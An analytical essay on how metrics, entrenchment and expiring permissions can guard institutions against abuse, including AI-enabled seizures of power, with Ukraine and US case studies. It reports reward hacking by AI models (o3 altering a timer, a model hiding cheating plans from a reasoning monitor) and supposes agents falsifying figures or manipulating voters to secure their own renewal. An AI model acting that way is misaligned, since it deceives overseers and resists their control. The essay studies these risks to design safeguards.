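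Optimism, which runs a network built on Ethereum, ran a trial of futarchy in 2025. Forecasters using play money in prediction markets and the organisation's usual grants council each picked five projects to receive grants. The goal was to increase the deposits held in the projects' programs about three months later. The markets' picks did better in total but varied more, and the forecasters predicted increases several times larger than the actual ones. Five projects on each side are too few to settle which method chooses better. The measure was also weak, since the dollar value of deposits rises with the price of ether. Forecasters lost no real money when they were wrong, so the inflated forecasts may be due more to the use of play money than to futarchy itself.

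### When AI systems pursue the number

AI developers train models by rewarding high scores, so they have more experience than most governments of how strong incentives can distort a measure. In June 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one case, it was asked to make a program run faster and altered the timer instead. On another set of tasks the rate was below 1 per cent. METR thought the difference was partly because the model could see exactly how the scoring worked in the first set.

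Judging institutions by measured results creates a conflict with transparency. Publishing the formula behind a metric helps outsiders check it, but it also helps an AI system find the easiest way to raise the score. An institution can reduce this conflict by publishing what it measures and keeping secret which cases it will check.

Monitoring for cheating has a similar weakness if the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI described training a model while a second model monitored its written reasoning and penalised any plan to cheat. The model largely stopped writing down such plans but continued to cheat, so the monitor was no longer a good measure of its honesty.

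Results can be falsified without a corrupt official. A health minister could tell an AI system to raise reported vaccination coverage, and it might do so by reclassifying children who missed a dose. The minister would then benefit from a fraud that nobody ordered. Inflating figures on the scale seen under Gavi's scheme once required record-keepers in many clinics, any of whom might have exposed it, but a single AI system that compiles the national figures could do it alone.

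AI also eases one cause of the multitask problem, limited working hours. A ministry that needs more follow-up visits can run more copies of a model instead of taking effort from other tasks, so *s* in the formula might be close to zero. Strong rewards could still make one task suffer for another, even though a low *s* seems to justify them. If training rewards a model for closing cases quickly, it may learn to close them without investigating, and extra copies will do the same.

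AI could help most by measuring things that used to be too expensive to measure. Programs can estimate crop yields or road damage from satellite images, and language models can mark essays or process recorded interviews from a household survey. Rewards can then depend on more of a job, leaving fewer unmeasured parts for people to neglect. But people can learn to game an AI marker, for example with essays that only sound thoughtful, and a system that runs on the same model as the marker may learn especially well how to get high marks from it.

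AI traders might improve betting markets by studying thousands of small proposals that no person would bother with. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a related mechanism for governing AI agents themselves. People affected by an agent would pay to let it run or to stop it, and the result would set how much computing power it gets. The scheme adds up the square roots of the payments on each side, then squares each total. Five supporters who pay 4 each would count for (5 × 2)² = 100 and outweigh one opponent who pays 36 and counts for 36. Like square-root voting in a DAO, this works only if nobody can pose as several people.

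Chandra and colleagues restrict the idea to agents whose results outsiders can verify and whose harm can be undone. They say the main unsolved problem is that an agent could manipulate the people who govern it. An agent that needs votes to keep running has a reason to look successful, much as an autocrat does before an election.

The safest measure is one that the system has never been rewarded for improving. A health ministry could reward its AI systems for the coverage that clinics report, and have an independent office survey a few hundred randomly chosen homes each year. The survey results would not be used to train the systems, and nobody in the ministry would know the addresses in advance. If reported coverage rose by ten points and the survey found no change, the office would know that the reported figure had risen without a real increase in coverage.

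## Who can switch the safeguards off

A health minister who dislikes the results of an independent survey may cancel it. How long a safeguard lasts depends on its entrenchment, meaning how hard it is for the people it checks to remove it. PolicyEd, an educational website, reproduces a passage in which Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that a rule has very different effects depending on whether a ruler can readily revise it. A survey office that the minister can close at will may soften its findings before anyone threatens it.

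Legal entrenchment means that removing the safeguard requires a difficult procedure, such as a two-thirds vote or a month's notice. It works only if somebody enforces the procedure. Technical entrenchment builds the obstacle into a machine, such as a payment system that will not pay without four of seven digital keys. It lasts until somebody replaces the machine or forces the key holders to sign. Political entrenchment means that other people will resist the removal so strongly that it is not worth trying. Legal and technical entrenchment both depend on political entrenchment, because a ruler whom nobody resists can ignore a court and send soldiers to a data centre.

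### Why each group waits for the other

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a president wants to close the national audit office. Trade unions and business owners would each lose 3 if it closed, and each would lose 1 by resisting. The president backs down only if both resist.

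| | Owners resist | Owners stay quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Unions resist | Each loses 1 | Unions lose 4, owners lose 3 |
| Unions stay quiet | Unions lose 3, owners lose 4 | Each loses 3 |

Suppose the unions believe the owners will resist with probability *p*. The unions lose 3 if they stay quiet and an average of 1 + 3(1 − *p*) if they resist, so they should resist only if *p* is above one third. The owners face the same choice. Two countries with the same constitution and equally unhappy citizens can therefore end up with opposite results if the two groups expect each other to resist in one country but not in the other.

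A clear public rule raises *p*. Suppose the owners will resist 80 per cent of the time if they recognise that the president has broken a rule. If the rule forbids the president to close the office, and newspapers report the closure, the owners might have a 90 per cent chance of recognising the breach. Then *p* is 72 per cent and the unions act. If the rule only requires the president to "respect" the office, and the president deprives it of staff, the chance of recognition might be 30 per cent. Then *p* is 24 per cent, and the unions stay quiet even if they know exactly what has happened.

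Transparency and divided power are therefore both needed. Publishing the closure achieves little if everyone with the power to resist owes their job to the president. Even when power is divided, the division achieves little if each holder doubts that the others have noticed the closure.

The president can also split the groups. If the owners get a tax cut worth 2.5, they lose only 0.5 from the closure. Resisting would take 1 from them, so they will not resist, whatever the unions do. Weingast emphasises that groups find it hard to overcome such asymmetries on their own. The owners might still resist if they expect to need the unions' help later, when the president turns on them. In Weingast's account, democracy is stable when respecting its limits is in officials' own interest.

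### Ukraine: a reversal in nine days

Ukraine has a bureau that investigates high-level corruption, NABU, and a specialised prosecutor's office, SAPO. According to UNIAN's *Zelenskyy responded for the first time on whether he would intervene*, the security service and other agencies carried out at least 70 searches aimed at NABU employees on 21 July 2025. The next day, with 263 votes, parliament passed a law that let the prosecutor general transfer NABU's cases to other agencies and instruct SAPO's prosecutors. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that members had added these powers at the last minute to a bill about missing persons. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the law the same day.

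Thousands of people protested in Kyiv and other cities, in the first mass demonstrations against the government since Russia's full-scale invasion. The European Union privately warned that it might suspend some funding, according to Ukrainian media cited in The Kyiv Independent's *Following street protests, Zelensky signs law restoring independence of anti-graft bodies* (2025). Zelensky proposed a new bill within two days. On 31 July parliament restored the agencies' independence by 331 votes to none.

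Parliament has 450 seats, so at least 144 members must have voted for both laws. One member of Zelensky's party told the newspaper that most of the party's members had thought the first bill came from the president and that American and European partners had agreed to it. Another said that he and his colleagues had been under pressure to support it. Their votes seem to have depended heavily on what they thought others would accept, as the game would predict.

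Ukraine's case is weaker evidence about what protests alone can achieve, because their effect cannot be separated from the effect of outside funding. The EU and its members had made about $180 billion available to Ukraine since 2022, and few governments depend so much on an outside funder that cares about corruption.

The reversal was also incomplete. The new law ordered the security service to run background checks on the agencies' staff, according to ZMINA's *Ukrainian parliament supported the return of NABU and SAP independence* (2025). The July law's abolition of competitive selection for senior prosecutors stayed in force, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian parliament passes EU-linked prosecution reform bill slammed by anti-graft experts*. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee blocked five anti-corruption bills by leaving them off the agenda, although about €2.1 billion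 of EU money depended on a package that included them (The Kyiv Independent, *Scandal erupts over Ukraine's parliament move to block key EU integration bills*). Small procedural steps are harder to oppose because each group that might object has more reason to doubt that the others will care.

Later events suggest that the agencies' independence was worth defending. A NABU investigation into bribery by organised criminals led to the removal of the prosecutor general, Ruslan Kravchenko, who fled the country in September 2026. The July 2025 law would have allowed the prosecutor general to take the case away from NABU.

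In 2026, Edi Rama proposed limiting the suspension of indicted ministers in Albania. A reasonable argument for this is that suspension penalises ministers before any court has convicted them and lets prosecutors disrupt an elected government with an accusation. But indicted ministers who stay in office keep control of records and of staff who may be witnesses. The proposal would have left the anti-corruption prosecutors in place while weakening one consequence of their work. People who would have opposed closing the prosecution office could easily disagree about whether this change was acceptable.

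### The American inspectors general

Inspectors general look for fraud and abuse inside American government agencies. On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Donald Trump dismissed 17 of them. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that they received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities". The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. He gave neither, and the agencies cut off the inspectors' access to buildings and computers.

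Eight of the dismissed inspectors sued, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case* records the litigation. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors because he could give notice and lawfully dismiss them again 30 days later. He had already nominated replacements for several of them. She put the case on hold pending a Supreme Court ruling in a related dispute, and by late July 2026 the inspectors had won no remedy.

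*Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General*, by the advocacy group American Oversight, notes that some of the inspectors' offices had been examining companies owned by Elon Musk, then an ally of the president. The Pentagon inspector's office, for example, had opened a review of whether SpaceX followed rules that protect state secrets. This is weak evidence of a motive, because the dismissals covered nearly every cabinet department, but such broad dismissals can disrupt an awkward inquiry even if nobody intended them to.

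The Supreme Court decided the related dispute, *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) explains that the Court let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without the reasons the law required, and overturned most of what remained of a 1935 precedent. According to Jones Day (2026), Congress can no longer protect the heads of executive agencies from dismissal, but the ruling does not directly address lower officials. On the same day the Court gave the Federal Reserve more protection, holding that the administration had dismissed a member of the Fed's board without letting her argue her case (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026).

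A democratic argument for the *Slaughter* ruling is that if the president controls the whole executive branch, voters know whom to blame for its failures. But an inspector whom the president can dismiss at will is a poor check on the president.

Ordinary staff have kept some protection. In July 2026 an appeals court ruled that American intelligence agencies had to offer dismissed officers the reassignment and appeals promised in the agencies' own rules, according to Law & Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*. The officers had no right to keep their jobs, so the ruling mainly gained them time. In October another judge rejected the administration's argument that civil service law takes away the president's powers (Wagner 2026, in *Judge*).

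### When a leader needs fewer people

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends against AI-enabled coups, but says that no single person can remove others, such as technically enforced terms of service and government oversight. It adds that a leader might consider seizing power only after seeing a clear opportunity, so safeguards could help even if a determined leader could eventually defeat them.

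Government oversight is an outside check on an AI company's chief executive, who cannot dismiss the officials involved. As the American case shows, it is a much weaker check on a head of state who can. Oversight of government AI therefore needs to rest with a legislature, court or other body that the head of state does not control. Technically enforced terms of service can stop a ministry from misusing a rented model, but probably not a government that takes over the company and its keys.

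The table assumes that joint resistance works, but AI could change that. People without jobs cannot strike, as Forethought's Rose Hadshar told the 80,000 Hours podcast. If AI systems can replace both the unions' members and the owners' firms, each group loses 4 even when both resist, and staying quiet becomes the better choice whatever the other does. Leaders who rely on human followers also have a reason to accept some limits, because followers will trust promises more if somebody can hold the leader to them. Leaders who rely on AI workers would not have this reason, because those workers do not need promises.

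In the game, a leader who makes success look inevitable pushes *p* towards zero. A leader who controlled the AI systems people get their news from could do this without moving many troops.

### Can human checks keep up?

Hadshar's broader objection is that existing checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and may fail against large numbers of fast AI systems. Slow adoption does not reassure her, because an army might hardly use AI for years and then adopt it in a rush, without having learned how to vet it.

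The cases partly support this objection. Judge Reyes took eight months to rule on a breach of a 30-day notice period. Ukraine's parliament reversed its law in nine days, but the bill had passed and Zelensky had signed it by the first evening. If AI systems drafted orders and carried them out, a leader could do far more in those nine days.

Speed matters less where an abuse needs steps that AI cannot hurry, such as a scheduled vote or the delivery of equipment. Hadshar also suggests that manual work may be harder to automate than office work, so some workers could gain bargaining power before they lose it and use that time to strengthen institutions.

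Mandatory delays are the most direct answer to the problem of speed. If Ukraine had required a week between the last amendment and the vote, the protests would probably have started before the law passed. But the American notice period was also a mandatory delay, and the president skipped it with almost no consequences. In the Compound takeover, the delay worked because the software prevented the money from being released any earlier.

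A legislature could build a notice period into the system that controls an inspector's access. A dismissed inspector would keep access for 30 days unless a legislative committee approved the dismissal sooner with its own key. A president could still order guards to keep the inspector out, but that would be more conspicuous than revoking a password, so others would be more likely to react.

Forethought suggests that advanced AI might do a month's thinking in a day. A leader with such systems could fit two and a half years of planning into a 30-day wait. But a technically enforced delay would still postpone the action being planned, such as loading a new model into military drones. It makes sense to require a delay for loosening a safeguard but not for tightening one. An official could then pause a faulty AI system immediately but would have to wait before removing the overseer who had ordered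 a pause.

### Permission that runs out

Most safeguards stop an abuse only if somebody acts, so a leader can defeat them by dismissing that person. A permission that expires, by contrast, ends unless somebody renews it. In the scheme proposed by Chandra and colleagues, an AI agent's chips would run it only under a digitally signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date. The chips could check the licence without an internet connection. When it expired, the people affected by the agent would decide whether to renew it, but they could not raise the budget above a safety limit set by outside testing. If a leader dismissed everyone who could sign a renewal, the agent would stop.

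This is stronger than a power to object, as long as the chips are sound and the leader does not have the signing key. Several independent bodies could share the key under a threshold rule. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that companies have little commercial reason to accept such control, and therefore expect it mainly where regulators require it or where an agent's users already govern themselves.

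The scheme gives the agent no money and no vote, but the agent could still manipulate voters, a problem that Chandra and colleagues leave open. Voters will judge the agent largely by its record, which it helps to create. An agent that handles benefit claims could approve them unusually quickly in the month before a renewal, or tell claimants that their payments depend on its being renewed. Auditors could discourage the quick approvals by judging the agent on randomly chosen weeks, but this would do little to prevent persuasion.

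### Protecting people who speak up

If AI reduces the number of people in a scheme, exposure depends more on each person who remains. If legal protection and a safe way to report raised each person's chance of exposing a ten-person scheme from 2 to 10 per cent, the total chance of exposure would rise from 18 to 65 per cent. But each of the ten would need roughly a one in three chance of speaking up to match the deterrent of the original 200 people. Whistleblower protection can restore part of the deterrent that automation removes, but probably not all of it, since a leader will keep the ten most loyal people.

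California's AI transparency law requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous way to report dangers, and bars them from retaliating against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a colleague planting a secret loyalty in a model might not qualify for that protection. A law meant to prevent seizures of power should therefore cover all staff and contractors, and should name secret loyalties.

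The person who receives a whistleblower's report needs protection too. American Oversight recalls that in 2020 Trump dismissed the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had shared with Congress a whistleblower's complaint about the president's dealings with Ukraine. Whistleblowers should therefore be able to report to several bodies that answer to different people, such as a court, a legislative committee and an independent regulator.

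Hadshar notes that AI systems that replace employees may have no good way to blow the whistle. Developers could give them a channel to an outside body, which would be especially useful in offices where few people remain. But someone could feed a system forged documents so that it accused an innocent rival, and a corrupt developer could train it to report nothing. People should investigate its reports before imposing any penalty.

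### AI tools for overseers

Hadshar expects AI to make finding the truth much easier, but expects governments and large companies to benefit most because they have more data and computing power. If one company is far ahead, its own systems may be the only ones able to vet its products. Overseers therefore need good tools before any company gets that far ahead.

Such tools would not have helped the American inspectors much in court. The president's failure to give notice was obvious without AI, and the judge spent nine months waiting for the Supreme Court. Better tools help most when the breach is hidden, as with a clause about prosecutors in a bill on missing persons. An AI system could flag that clause within seconds. It would be more useful if it alerted parliament, journalists and foreign funders at the same time and told each of them who else had been warned. In the game, the unions learn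 about the breach from either a private or a shared alert, but from a shared one they also learn that the owners know.

### Locking in mistakes

Strong entrenchment protects bad safeguards as well as good ones. According to UNN's *NABU, SAPO and HACC are turning into a "parallel government"*, The Economist argued in 2026 that Ukraine's anti-corruption bodies had "become a law unto themselves" and could choose when to intervene in politics. It also warned that the intimate information they collect could become a political weapon. UNN adds that Poland decided in 2026 to disband its anti-corruption bureau after the public lost trust in it.

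These criticisms could still be valid even though their timing suits the officials NABU is investigating. An overseer that nobody can remove is a target for capture. The danger is greater if a mistake becomes entrenched in a widely used AI model.

Letting powers expire while keeping the checks on them in force can limit the damage. A parliament could authorise an AI fraud detector for two years, after which it would stop unless parliament and the audit office both renewed it. The audit office's right to inspect the detector would continue unless parliament voted to end that right both before and after an election. If the detector proved biased, parliament could let its authorisation expire. A corrupt audit office would be harder to remove, and might do several years of harm before the second vote. Courts should therefore be able to remove individual auditors for proven misconduct without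 closing the office.
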